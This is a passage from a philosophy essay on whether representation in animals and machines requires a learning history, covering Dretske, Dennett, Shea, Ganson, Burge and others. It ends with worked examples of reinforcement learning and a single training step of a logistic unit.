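Dennett argues for this by comparing conditioning with natural selection. Both work by trial and error, although in evolution the trials are whole animals. Frogs with a useful connection between eye and tongue left more descendants than frogs without one. So if conditioning gives one of the rat's states the function of indicating a light, natural selection should give the frog's state a function too. In Dennett's terms, "hard" wiring can acquire over the lifetime of a species whatever "soft" wiring can acquire in an organism's lifetime.

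The zoologist Konrad Lorenz had drawn a similar parallel in 1965. As Cofnas (2017) explains in *Innateness as genetic adaptation*, Lorenz believed that the information that fits an animal to its surroundings could come only from the individual's own experience or from the experience of its species, which natural selection accumulates in the genome.

The comparison also affects the new-cue condition, because a lineage can gain new cues too. Some animals might detect a predator only by smell, their descendants might evolve to detect it by sound, and the lineage could keep gaining cues indefinitely. Dretske could answer that the state belongs to an individual animal, which never gains new cues itself. This answer has some force, since a lineage has no inner states, but he would still need a reason to favor changes within one lifetime.

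Dennett's example of a drinks machine moved to Panama shows that a function can change while the mechanism stays the same. If a local franchise-holder chose the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, it correctly identifies the first one someone inserts, because detecting them is now its function. If the machine arrived by mistake, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa means nothing, and later ones acquire a meaning only once someone sees that the machine is useful and puts it to work. Dennett also imagines that the machine has a counter, a very simple memory that still shows its total from ten years of American service, but this makes no difference. The machine gets its function from its new owners' choice, without learning anything.

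Natural selection can change functions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites penguins, whose flippers no longer have the function of flight, although their distant ancestors' forelimbs did. For this reason, some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines a thing's function. The function of an inborn state could change in the same way. Suppose predators that evolved an inborn aversion to brightly coloured, poisonous prey now live among harmless mimics, which then begin to carry a dangerous parasite. If selection now preserves the aversion because of the parasite, the predators' visual state will come to indicate the parasite instead of the poison, without any change in their brains.

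Dennett does not try to say after how many generations the meaning changes, a question that is the exact counterpart of Fodor's about when learning ends. On Dennett's view, when the facts about selection support two interpretations equally well, neither is the correct one. His example is a visual mechanism, found in animals from fish to humans, that responds to patterns with a vertical line of symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that before there were buildings, almost the only such pattern in nature was another animal facing the viewer. The mechanism's response could therefore mean "vertical symmetry on the retina" or, roughly, "someone is looking at you", where "someone" might be a predator, a rival or a mate.

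Dennett argues that if learning could provide the definite content that Dretske wanted, natural selection could too. This does not show that inborn states have such content, and Dennett thinks that neither process can provide it. Someone who believes in definite original content can accept the comparison between learning and selection but will need a different account of how either produces that content.

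### Does a cuckoo chick have beliefs?

The cuckoo seems to support Dretske's answer to Dennett, that beliefs and desires explain behaviour acquired during an individual's life. A newly hatched cuckoo looks for other eggs and tries to roll them out of the nest, which removes its rivals for the foster parents' attention. It would be strange to say that the chick believes the eggs contain rivals, and Dennett agrees that it has no idea what its behaviour is for. The behaviour has a good reason, but that reason may be "free-floating", meaning that natural selection favoured the behaviour for that reason without the chick having to represent it.

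Conditioning a rat to press a bar strengthens a connection in its brain but gives the rat no insight into what its inner states mean, and Dennett thinks no history of learning could. If we deny that the chick has beliefs because it does not understand what it is doing, we should deny that the rat has them too.

We may also hesitate about the chick because its behaviour seems so rigid. A different chick might wait until the foster parents have flown off, start with the egg nearest to hatching and clear away a twig blocking its path. Most people would be more willing to say that this chick has beliefs, even if it had learned no more than the real one. If so, our ordinary use of "belief" depends at least partly on flexibility and not on learning, which counts against Dretske's answer as a claim about what we ordinarily mean. He could reserve the word for learned states, but his answer would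 then be a choice about terminology.

A better defence of Dretske starts from the limits of what selection can explain. Suppose an orchestra accepts only musicians who can sight-read. Its auditions explain why every member can sight-read, but not why the second oboist can, because she learned through years of lessons. Similarly, natural selection explains why a certain kind of wiring is common among frogs, but a particular frog has that wiring because of its genes and development. Conditioning is more like the oboist's lessons, because it changed the brain of the individual rat whose behaviour we want to explain.

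The comparison is inexact because auditions do not produce musicians, whereas selection affects which frogs are born and what genes they inherit. Shea (2012), in *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, gives an example in which selection seems to explain something about individual development. In the purple-throated carib, a Caribbean hummingbird, males grow bills that fit the short, straight flowers of one plant, and females grow longer, curved bills that fit the flowers of another. The bills develop without any contact with the flowers, and Shea attributes the match to a history of selection that made the matching genetic variants more common. This does explain the bird's bill, but through what happened to its ancestors, while the rat's own experience explains its bar-pressing.

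Dretske has a principled reason to treat learned behaviour separately when explaining what an individual does, but that reason doesn't extend to content in general. A frog's state may have the function of indicating prey, and may be wrong, even if only its ancestors' experience explains how it got that function.

A history of selection can fit an animal to its surroundings without giving it a state that indicates anything from moment to moment. The hummingbird's bill carries information about the shape of the flowers, but it stays the same whatever the bird is looking at, whereas the frog's state occurs when a small dark object passes and stops afterwards. In what Shea calls "inherited representation", the genes carry the representation. On this account, the DNA system has the function of passing traits down the generations, so a gene can carry information that development may follow correctly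 or incorrectly. Such a theory could be true even if no state of the adult animal's brain represented anything.

Shea introduces the idea as a replacement for the concept of innateness, which is difficult to apply to human psychology. Under a narrow definition of "learning", many abilities that vary with people's surroundings are unlearned, but if learning includes every case in which a developing individual takes information from the environment, many universal human traits are learned. Culture makes it even harder to separate the learned from the unlearned. Suppose a girl's parents teach her to soak a poisonous root before eating it. She learned the habit, so it isn't hardwired, but earlier generations discovered that soaking removes the poison, and she may never test this herself. Her habit meets the origin condition if any kind of learning is enough, but it fits Dretske's model of recruitment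 less well because no unsoaked root ever made her ill.

### Perception and experience

Dretske's 1986 requirement seemed to deny content to inborn perception, but in 1988 he required learning only for content that explains behaviour. A frog's inborn visual state could then be about prey, and could be mistaken when an experimenter tosses the frog a lead pellet. But the fact that the state is about prey would not explain why the frog's tongue darted out.

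This restriction allows inborn perception to have content, but that content explains very little of what an animal does. The position is consistent but uncomfortable. If a newborn baby turns towards faces without having learned to, Dretske must say that the baby may see a face and turn towards it, but that the meaning of its visual state doesn't help explain why it turns.

Without a general learning requirement, Dretske also needs another way to show that the frog's state is about prey and not light on the retina. Millikan's theory offers one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, frogs can't live on light or retinal images, so the prey-catching mechanism can feed the frog as it fed the frog's ancestors only if the state corresponds to food. If this is right, an inborn state can be about something at a distance even though the frog has only one way of detecting it.

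In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske gave evolution a much larger role. Skokowski explains in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind* that the book divides the functions of indicating into systemic functions, which an animal inherits from the evolution of its species, and acquired functions, which it gains by learning. Both produce genuine representations. Dretske identifies experiences with "states whose representational properties are systemic" and thoughts with states whose representational properties are acquired.

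A child who sees a tree for the first time has the same visual experience as an adult looking from the same angle, but only the adult believes that it is a tree. Dretske compares learning to calibrating an instrument. The needle of a speedometer with a blank dial already varies with the car's speed, and markings put that information into a form that can guide what the driver does. Most people can likewise experience hundreds of colours but have concepts for only a few dozen. In *Experience as Representation*, Dretske adds that birds, bees and human infants experience movement without having the concept of movement, and that someone who cannot count can have a visual experience that represents five fingers rather than four.

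These claims are a large concession to critics of the learning requirement, because they allow evolution to produce representations without learning. The origin condition now applies to thought, but learning still has an indirect role in experience. As Skokowski explains, Dretske counts an inherited representation as an experience only if the animal could calibrate it into a belief. For example, in David Marr's theory of vision, the visual system detects "zero-crossings", which are mathematical features of an image that help it find edges. People cannot access these representations or form beliefs from them, so on Dretske's view these representations are not experiences.

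The theory implies that learning alone would not make a machine conscious. Learning might give the machine's states acquired functions, and so perhaps give the machine thoughts, but experience also requires functions that come from natural selection. Functions that a designer assigns don't qualify, because they depend on the designer's purposes, as the meaning of a gauge reading does. The machine could therefore learn indefinitely without having experiences, unless the process that built it counted as a kind of natural selection.

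We have good reasons to doubt this part of the theory. Dretske acknowledges that if experience depends on history, two biologically identical organisms could have different experiences, and that fewer philosophers accept this about experience than about belief. Davidson's swamp copy has no evolutionary history, so it would apparently have no experiences, even while it winced and complained of a headache. But we can reject Dretske's account of consciousness and still distinguish systemic from acquired functions, since a state can have the function of indicating something whether or not it is conscious.

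### Information and the success of a reflex

Ganson argues against Dretske's claim that inborn content explains nothing about behaviour, on behalf of what the paper calls the liberal view, on which even a reflex can involve representation. Opponents of this view, whom Ganson calls "chauvinists", usually require that a representation not depend on one specific stimulus to function. They would say that when bright light makes a pupil contract, the states between the light and the contraction are only links in a causal chain.

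Ganson proposes changing the information that a state carries while leaving its causes and effects alone. Suppose that the predators born with an aversion to bright warning colours live near 100 brightly coloured animals, of which 90 are honest signallers, meaning that they are dangerous to eat, and 10 are harmless mimics. A predator that meets and avoids each animal once is right 90 times in 100. If the numbers change to 10 honest signallers and 90 mimics, the same light reaches the predator's eyes, the same inner state occurs, and the predator turns away as before, but it is right only 10 times in 100.

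Ganson measures success in this way, by the percentage of avoidance responses that are correct. This percentage is not quite a measure of information, however. A state carries information about danger only if it changes the probability of danger, and that also depends on the other animals in the area. If there are 100 dull-coloured animals as well, and the predator is equally likely to meet any of the 200, we can compare three cases:

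| Case | Dangerous bright animals | Dangerous dull animals | Correct avoidance | Chance that any animal is dangerous | Chance that a bright animal is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly honest signals | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Mostly mimics | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Danger everywhere | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

When most animals are dangerous, whatever their colour, the predator is still right 90% of the time, but the colours carry no information, because it would do equally well by avoiding animals at random. A better measure is how much the predator gains by responding to colour. When most signals are honest, avoiding bright animals is right 40 percentage points more often than avoiding animals at random. In the other two cases there is no gain. With this correction the argument works, and information can explain why an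 inflexible response does better than chance.

It still doesn't explain why a particular predator turned away, since it would have turned away in all three cases. Ganson openly replaces Dretske's question about what produces behaviour with one about its success, arguing that we expect representations to explain why animals succeed and fail. That expectation is reasonable, but it doesn't refute Dretske's claim.

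Evolution connects the two questions. The predators' ancestors did well by avoiding bright animals because the colours correlated with danger, and their success explains why the aversion is now common. Information therefore helps to explain the population's behaviour as well as its success. But this repeats Dennett's comparison between evolution and learning and has the same limitation, because it explains the individual's behaviour only through its ancestors.

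William Ramsey raises a separate objection, comparing such reflexes to a gun. The movement of the firing pin is evidence that someone has pressed the trigger, but the pin's job is only to fire the bullet, and the information is irrelevant to that job. Ganson replies that biological reflexes can fail in a way that a gun cannot. Some molluscs, for example, close their shells when a shadow falls on them, because a shadow may mean a predator. If they moved to a place with no predators, the reflex would work just as before but would produce only false alarms.

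If a gun is meant to fire when its owner wants it to, its success may depend on trigger presses carrying information about what the owner wants. If accidental presses became more common, the gun would fail more often, even though its mechanism would be the same. Ganson could insist that the gun is only meant to fire when someone presses the trigger, but we could equally insist that the mollusc's reflex is only meant to close the shell when it gets dark. To reject that description, we have to say that natural selection preserved the reflex because shadows went with predators. Ganson assumes such a history, so the test can show that information is useful to a state's function now, but it cannot establish what the function is.

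The test can't be applied to some reflexes. The pupil needs to match the intensity of light at the eye, and that same intensity triggers the reflex, so there is no further fact that the light could stop indicating. Ganson still counts the receptor's signals as carrying information, because this gives a unified account of inflexible behaviour, in which one part of the animal sends a signal and another part responds. This reason is weaker than the one for warning colours, because a chain of causes alone could coordinate the pupil with the light equally well.

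The liberal view also extends beyond animals. Some plants use the length of the night to flower in the right season, and growers use artificial light to make them flower at other times. Under the lamps, light still controls flowering through the same process, but flowering no longer matches the season. By Ganson's test, the plant's light receptors therefore have the job of conveying information. Anyone sure that plants represent nothing will take this as an objection to the liberal view. A liberal can reply that representation in this minimal sense doesn't require a mind.

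Ganson also appeals to how biologists who study the senses describe tiger moths. When a moth hears a bat's calls and produces clicks that jam the bat's sonar, they say the moth is using information about the bat, even though the response is hardwired. But Ganson notes that the philosopher Tyler Burge accepts that the moth registers information and that this has a function, and still denies that the moth represents anything. Burge argues that biologists can explain what the moth does without calling any of its states accurate or inaccurate. The biologists' descriptions support the idea that information is important in rigid behaviour, but it is less clear that they support calling the moth's states representations.

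But if a representation is a state with the function of indicating something, Burge's restriction is an extra demand. Two birds might avoid a harmless striped fly, one because it was born with an aversion to stripes and the other because wasps have stung it. If selection can give a state the function of indicating danger, both birds are wrong about the fly, because each is in a state with that function when there is no danger. The state came to control the first bird's behaviour because of what stripes indicated to its ancestors, and the second bird's because of what stripes indicated in its own life. Learning may therefore be necessary for the kind of representation that Dretske called a belief, but not for representation in general.

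## Flexibility conditions that do not require a learning history

Representation may require more than the right function, even if it doesn't require learning. Few people think something in the eye represents the light merely because the pupil narrows when a lamp comes on. Many philosophers therefore add a condition on how a system currently uses a state, whatever the state's origin. Most of these conditions are versions of the flexible-use condition, but they differ over what must be able to vary.

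Ganson's simple version of the pupil reflex is a convenient test case. Light intensity is the only trigger. A signal travels from the retina to the iris, where muscles narrow the pupil.

### Many cues and many responses

Kim Sterelny's book *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) begins with animals that detect one cue and respond in one way. Some ants, for example, carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they detect oleic acid, which forms as a corpse decays. Browne explains in *The Evolution of the Human Mind* that such systems need few resources and are effective in stable surroundings, but fail easily when rival organisms hide or fake the cue. Evolution can improve these systems by enabling an animal to use several cues for the same thing, which Sterelny calls robust tracking, or to respond to it in several ways, which he calls response breadth.

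An animal with enough response breadth has what Sterelny calls decoupled representations. These are states that track something in the world but "do not have the function of controlling particular behaviors" (quoted in Ward 2026, *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*). The ant's state has such a function, because all it does is make the ant remove the corpse. A person who believes there is a dead mouse in the kitchen might pick it up, call someone else or eat out. The pupil reflex fails Sterelny's test like the ant's state, because it has one cue and one response.

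Sterelny's example of response breadth is a vervet monkey that sees a martial eagle and may hide, prepare to fight or become more alert. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, takes up an objection that Sterelny mentions in a footnote. Perhaps the monkey has three states, for an eagle that is far away, at middle distance or about to strike, and each produces a single response. The monkey would then be more like three ants than a person with a belief. Sterelny can reply that the monkey's broader state, which indicates an eagle at any distance, is still not tied to a single response.

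Papineau prefers a different test, on which a state is decoupled if it leads to different responses when combined with different motivational states. For example, an animal that recognises a fruit tree lies down in its shade when hot and climbs it to eat when hungry. The tree may look exactly the same on both occasions, so finer visual discrimination can't explain the difference in behaviour. But we would still have to check that the animal uses one state for both purposes, because it might respond to the visible shadow when hot and to the visible fruit when hungry. Frogs similarly use separate visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and escape looming threats, and damage to the visual system can remove one of these abilities but leave the others.

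The blog post *Decoupled Representation* (2005) points out that the number of responses is also a poor measure of decoupling. One animal might choose among many responses using only what is in front of it, while another might consult its long-term memory just to decide whether to stay or go. The second animal has fewer options, but its state seems more like a belief. Christensen's *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition* (2009) argues more broadly that decoupling, as Sterelny defines it, is found throughout the multicellular animals and doesn't capture what is special about beliefs. Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny against this criticism. Even if Christensen is right, decoupling could still be a reasonable condition on representation, which is meant to be more common than belief.

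Ward also points out that an animal's ability to respond in different ways to the same stimulus may show that it represents something, but doesn't show which of its states does the representing. An animal with beliefs also has reflexes, and what happens elsewhere in its brain doesn't turn the signals in those reflexes into representations.

### Standing in for something absent

John Haugeland proposed a different kind of independence in 1991. As *Cognitive Perspectives on Context-based Decisions and Explanations* (2021) explains, a system that represents must be able to take account of things that aren't always present to it. Something inside the system stands in for the absent thing and guides behaviour in its place. The stand-in must also belong to a general scheme, so that the system can use stand-ins of the same kind in many situations and can use them wrongly. Someone who plans a museum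 visit from home meets these requirements. A flower that turns towards the sun does not, because the sun's rays are there to direct it whenever it needs to turn. The pupil reflex fails for the same reason.

Haugeland needs the general scheme because real sunflowers come close to meeting his other requirements. Young plants follow the sun from east to west during the day and turn back to the east overnight. An internal daily clock controls this movement, so the clock seems to stand in for the sun while the sun is absent. But the plant can't use the clock to represent the position of anything else or combine it with other stand-ins to plan a new movement.

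Other philosophers and scientists ask only that a state can occur when the thing it represents is absent. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, regard this causal decoupling as the key to representation, partly because it allows for mistakes, as when a piece of rope triggers someone's representation of a snake. It does allow for them, but on its own it is a very weak condition, because almost any indicator can occur without its usual cause if something interferes with it. Pressing on a closed eye can make the retina send signals in the dark, and holding a thermometer can make it show a high temperature in a cold room. We still need a function to explain why such an occurrence is a mistake, and something like Haugeland's general scheme to exclude the thermometer.

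William Ramsey's version starts from the question of what a state has to do in a system to count as a representation, just as a pump counts as a pump because of what it does. Ward, following Ramsey, calls this the Job Description Challenge. In *The receptor notion and its problems*, Ramsey (2007) argues that a state doesn't meet the challenge merely by responding reliably to some condition. Our immune system responds reliably to infections, but we don't usually say that its job is to represent them. For Ramsey, the signal in the pupil reflex would be a relay switch rather than a representation.

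Unlike the other versions, Ramsey's requires a state's content to be relevant to how the system uses it. Models and maps meet this requirement. Suppose a robot plans its way across a building by trying out routes on an internal map. It draws conclusions about the building from the map, and they are useful only if the map matches the building. So we can't explain how the map helps the robot without mentioning what the map stands for.

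It is hard to say exactly what counts as a map, though. In the pupil reflex, brighter light produces a stronger signal, so the order of the signal strengths matches the order of the light intensities. One could call this a one-dimensional map. Ramsey's best reply is that nothing in the reflex uses this match to infer anything, which puts the emphasis on inference rather than on the map itself. According to Ganson, Ramsey would accept a receptor's signal as a representation if it played a part in learning or inference. On this view, a state that an animal was born with could qualify by playing a part in inference, even without learning.

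### The same result from different starting points

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, begins with what a system achieves. A squirrel raiding a bird feeder crawls along a thin branch, struggles with the wind, slips, recovers and gets past a collar meant to keep squirrels out. It reaches the nuts from many starting points and despite many disturbances. Shea calls an outcome of this kind a robust outcome function, and defines it by two requirements:

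1. The system produces the outcome in response to a range of different inputs.
2. It produces the outcome in a range of different relevant external conditions.

A ball that constantly shakes itself will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from almost anywhere inside it, but it fails the first requirement because its shaking doesn't depend on any input. Responding to small variations in one input doesn't meet the requirement either. A mechanism that switches on at 20°C will probably also switch on at 19.5°C, and Shea treats both temperatures as the same type of input. If it also switches on when the light gets brighter, it responds to two types.

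Shea requires more than robustness for representation. Natural selection, learning, design or a contribution to the organism's survival must explain why the system produces the outcome, and internal states with useful relations to the environment must help to produce it. Learning is only one of the possible explanations, so Shea's theory doesn't include the origin condition.

Shea also requires less flexibility in behaviour than Sterelny does. He does not require a system to have several means of reaching its goal, as some philosophers do, because evolution often produces one method that works in most circumstances. For example, a plant may scatter its seeds in every direction to get one into a gap in the forest, and may use several seasonal cues to time their release. Even the frog's tongue strike could meet Shea's requirements if different inputs trigger it and it succeeds in different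 conditions. The simple pupil reflex is a borderline case. It keeps the light on the retina within a suitable range in bright and dim surroundings, but it responds to only one type of input, so it seems to fail the requirement for different inputs.

Ward makes the opposite choice about states that direct a system's behavior. A motor neuron that makes one muscle contract is a mere trigger, but a state of the premotor cortex, a region that helps to prepare movements, can bring about grasping with different fingers and from different hand positions. Ward counts the premotor state as a representation because it can produce the same outcome through different movements, even if it never has. Signals to the iris would be triggers on this view.

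Reaching for an object shows how flexibility in the present differs from the ability to learn. If an experimenter secretly moves the target while a person is reaching for it, the person's arm changes course and still reaches it. A slower mechanism keeps these corrections accurate. People wearing prism goggles that shift everything they see by 15 degrees miss by nearly that much at first, but they learn to compensate over a series of attempts. Shea reports that patients with damage to the cerebellum can still correct a reach in progress but don't adapt to the goggles. These patients can still use what they see flexibly, even though they have lost one way of learning to use it differently.

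### Seeing one size at different distances

Tyler Burge locates the important kind of flexibility in perception. His *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) distinguishes a state that merely registers what is happening at the sense organs from one that represents something beyond them. The difference is perceptual constancy, the ability to perceive a thing or property as the same while the stimulation it produces changes greatly.

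Size is the easiest example. An object of height s at distance d takes up an angle in the visual field of

θ = 2 arctan(s / 2d).

An adult 1.8 m tall takes up about 20.4° of the visual field at a distance of 5 m and 10.3° at 10 m. A child 0.9 m tall at 5 m also takes up 10.3°. A state that tracked visual angle would therefore be the same for the distant adult and the nearby child. To track size instead, the state would have to depend on both the angle and cues about distance, and it would stay the same as the adult walked away.

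The pupil reflex lacks this kind of constancy. A weak lamp close by and a strong lamp far away can put the same amount of light on the retina, and the pupil constricts equally in both cases.

Constancy may also help with the problem of the magnetic bacteria, whose inner state could be about the sediment or the nearby magnetic field. A state with size constancy responds to many combinations of angles and distance cues, and all that unites them is that an object of the same size would normally produce each one. This is a good reason to say that the state indicates size rather than a long list of combinations, and it doesn't depend on whether the animal can learn new cues.

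Constancy does not have to be learned either. In 1990 the psychologists Alan Slater, Anthony Mattock and Elizabeth Brown repeatedly showed newborns a cube at different distances. They then showed the newborns the same cube beside one of a different size, placed so that both took up the same visual angle. The newborns looked longer at the new cube, which suggests that they had noticed its real size.

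It is less clear that constancy is sufficient for representation. A camera with a rangefinder could multiply an object's visual angle by its distance to get a steady estimate of its size, but many people would hesitate to say that the camera perceives anything. Ward notes that Burge regards constancies as roughly necessary and sufficient for perceptual representation, but not as an independent criterion, because the definition of a constancy already mentions representing. Constancy is therefore more useful as a sign of representation than as an explanation of it.

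### Can the system find its own mistakes?

On all of these accounts, a state can be wrong without the system ever finding out. A frog that swallows a lead pellet has made a mistake because of what its visual state is for, even if the frog never notices. Mark Bickhard, a psychologist and philosopher, objects that a mistake of this kind exists only for an observer who knows the frog's evolutionary history. He argues that if whether the content is true or false can't affect what the frog does, then it is not content for the frog. On his view, a system has representations of its own only if it can detect, at least sometimes, that they are false.

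This seems to require the system to compare its representation with the world, which it can't do without representing the world again. Bickhard avoids the regress by starting from action. When a frog flicks out its tongue, its inner organisation anticipates a certain result, such as feeling something edible in its mouth. This anticipation presupposes that the world is suitable for that action. If the result doesn't follow, the presupposition was false, and the frog can register the failure from the difference between the state it ends up in and the state it anticipated, without representing the fly again.

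The philosopher Colin Allen uses error detection as evidence that an animal has a concept. He proposes that we can reasonably attribute a concept of trees to an animal if it can systematically tell some trees from other things, detect some of its own mistakes in doing so, and learn to make the distinction better as a result. The animal must be able to learn, but it need not have acquired the concept by learning, so his proposal is closer to the revision condition than to the origin condition.

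The pupil reflex fails the condition even though it is a feedback loop, because the loop corrects the amount of light and not mistakes about that amount. Too much light narrows the pupil, which reduces the light and so weakens the signal. If a fault in the retina made the signal too strong, the pupil would narrow too far, and nothing in the reflex would detect the error.

The main objection to requiring error detection is that much of perception would fail this requirement. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after we measure them. We detect the mistake, but our visual system never corrects it. Bickhard could reply that a system needs only a general ability to detect errors, not the ability to detect each one. This reply helps with the illusion, because vision does adapt to other errors, such as those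 caused by prism goggles. It works less well for an animal whose perceptual system is fixed, or for the cerebellar patients, who can't recalibrate their reaching. Those patients surely still see the target in a certain place, and with the goggles on they see it in the wrong place. Error detection therefore seems too strong to require of every representation, though this doesn't count against Allen, who offers it only as evidence.

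### Pressing for food that has lost its value

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a more specific test in 1990. They argued that an animal's action is goal-directed, meaning that a belief and a desire explain it, only if it meets two criteria. The action must depend on the animal's knowledge that the action produces a certain outcome (the belief criterion) and on that outcome's current value to the animal (the desire criterion).

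Behaviour can look goal-directed but fail the belief criterion. We naturally assume that a chick runs to a bowl of food because it believes this will get it the food. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger arranged for the bowl to retreat at twice the chick's speed when the chick approached and to come closer when the chick moved away. The chicks kept chasing the bowl, so their running failed the criterion because it didn't depend on what it achieved.

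Psychologists test the desire criterion with outcome devaluation. An animal first learns to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food worthless to the animal, for example by making it ill after it eats some. Finally, the animal gets the lever back, but pressing it now delivers nothing, so the animal can't learn during the test that pressing leads to food it no longer wants. A second group, whose food keeps its value, shows how quickly pressing fades from the lack of food alone.

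Two simple agents show what the test reveals. Both have learned to press for food worth 10, and both could groom themselves instead, which is worth 3. The first agent has stored only "pressing is worth 10". It changes this number after each press by the rule

new value = old value + 0.2 × (reward received − old value).

The second has stored "pressing gives food" and works out the value of pressing when it needs to:

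value of pressing = probability of food given a press × current value of food.

Before the devaluation this gives 1 × 10 = 10, so the agents behave alike. Afterwards the food is worth 0, so the second agent calculates 1 × 0 = 0 and grooms from the start of the test, without any new experience of pressing. The first agent's stored value is still 10, because the agent hasn't pressed the lever since the food changed. As it presses without reward, the value falls to 8, 6.4, 5.12, 4.10, 3.28 and 2.62, and the agent starts grooming only after the sixth press.

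These agents correspond to two kinds of reinforcement learning. The first is model-free, meaning it stores the values of actions but not their outcomes. The second is model-based. It has what *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2021) calls a predictive world model, although this one contains a single fact. Both agents learned, so both have the kind of history that the origin condition requires.

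Papineau draws nearly the same distinction between two forms of conditioning in animals. In stimulus-response conditioning, the sound of a bell makes a rat press a lever whether or not it is hungry. In response-outcome conditioning, the rat also registers that pressing produces food, so it presses at the bell only when it is hungry. It might also learn to pull a chain at the same bell when thirsty, and its state for the bell would then be decoupled in Papineau's sense. Papineau thinks that associations of this kind can explain Dickinson's results with rats, so an animal need not use higher-level reasoning to pass the devaluation test.

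Sensitivity to hunger is weaker evidence than sensitivity to devaluation. A rat that had practised both hungry and full might have learned the simple rule "press when there is a bell and an empty stomach", in which hunger is just one more stimulus and nothing about food is stored. Papineau considered the same kind of objection in the case of the vervet monkey. The devaluation test is less open to this objection because the rat has had no chance to press the lever since the food lost its value, so it has to combine two things it learned separately.

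### Agents with goals and agents with models

Patrick Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that only systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents. Supervised learning adjusts a system so that its outputs match correct answers. In reinforcement learning, an output may also affect what the system encounters next. Butlin argues that systems of both kinds satisfy Dretske's criteria for agency, since both learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. He doesn't think this is enough, because only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, which is their value as a means to something later.

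Suppose a system can either press a button, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or open a door, which gives no immediate reward but leads to a reward of 10. Reinforcement learning can teach the system to open the door because that choice gives the larger total reward. A system that learns to label photographs can be right or wrong about each one, but it has no such trade-off to learn. The label it gives one photograph doesn't normally affect which photograph comes next, so a worse label now doesn't lead to a better result later.

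Butlin draws a real distinction between the two kinds of training but doesn't require the flexibility that devaluation experiments test. A model-free system can learn that opening the door is worth 10 without storing what is behind it. If someone replaced the reward with something worthless, the system would keep opening the door until further experience lowered the stored value. It would be an agent on Butlin's account, because its training was sensitive to the effects of its outputs, but it would fail the desire criterion. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency more narrowly, as the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, so the model-free system would not be an agent on that definition.

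### Flexible from birth, rigid after training

A state can meet the conditions on present use but fail the origin condition, or the reverse. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* hunt other spiders, and their ability to recognise prey seems to be largely inborn. In experiments published in 1997, Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson put *Portia* on a platform from which it could see its prey but not reach it directly. The spider had to climb down, lose sight of the prey and choose between two routes, only one of which led to the prey. The spiders chose the correct route more often than chance would predict. Some state in the spider must have kept track of where the prey was while it was out of view, and must have been able to guide different movements depending on the layout. If the spider didn't have to learn to use the state this way, the state fails the origin condition but does well on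 Haugeland's and Ward's tests.

Laboratory rats provide the opposite case, in which a longer learning history made behaviour less flexible. Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less when the food lost its value, whereas rats that had made 500 kept pressing as before. All of the rats had learned to press by being rewarded, so they all met the origin condition.

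## Whether training a neural network is the required kind of learning

A rat that learns to press a bar when a light comes on meets the origin condition, because its own experience gave one of its inner states control over the pressing. Engineers say that networks learn too, but they may mean a different process. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge 2024) describes a viewpoint from which a network is only a mathematical function with adjustable parameters, and its "learning" is only the repeated fitting of those parameters to data. This description is accurate but incomplete, as it would be to describe a sea slug's conditioning as nothing but chemical changes at the junctions between its nerve cells. Dretske's account requires that a state gain control over behaviour because of what it indicates, and we can check whether this happens in a network small enough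 to calculate by hand.

### One training step

The network is a single unit with two inputs, "light" and "tone", each of which is 1 when on and 0 when off. Its output is the probability it gives to food arriving:

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = (light weight × light) + (tone weight × tone) + bias.

Statisticians call this a logistic unit. The bias is an adjustable number that doesn't depend on either input. The two weights and the bias all start at 0, so at first the output is 0.5 whatever the inputs are.

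The training data contain each combination of light and tone once, and food comes exactly when the light is on. With the same logarithmic loss as in pretraining, gradient descent reduces to a simple rule:

change in weight = learning rate × error × input,

where the error is the correct answer minus the output. With a learning rate of 1, we only have to add up the last two columns:

| Light | Tone | Food | Output | Error | Error × light | Error × tone |
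|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | | | | 0 | +1.0 | 0 |

The light weight rises to 1, while the tone weight and the bias stay at 0 because the errors cancel out. The unit now gives food a probability of 0.73 when the light is on and still 0.5 when it is off.

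This is very similar to recruitment in the rat. The unit begins with one input for the light and another for the tone, and neither affects its output. Food then comes with the light, and the weight on the light input grows. If food had come with the tone instead, the tone weight would have risen to 1 and the light weight would have stayed at 0. What the light input indicated is therefore part of the structuring cause of the unit's behaviour. Nobody had to pick the light for this role, since a programmer can write the update rule without knowing which input predicts food.

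However, indication and control do not match perfectly. On the second step, the errors with the light on have shrunk to 0.27, but those with the light off are still −0.5. The tone is on in one case of each kind, so its weight changes by 0.27 − 0.5, or −0.23. The tone now has some control over the output even though it carries no information about food. Its weight eventually becomes negligible beside the light's, but the example shows that an input can have a nonzero weight even if training has not recruited it as an indicator.

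Larger networks also differ from Dretske's description in when the indicator appears. The rat's state already indicated the light before conditioning began, whereas the units in the middle layers of an untrained network respond to random mixtures of inputs. Training changes what such a unit responds to and what it affects at the same time, so it often creates an indicator while giving it control. This complicates the explanation but doesn't undermine it, because how much a unit's outgoing weight changes at each step depends on how well its activity matched the errors at that point. What the unit indicated during training therefore still helps to explain its final role.

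### Answers and rewards

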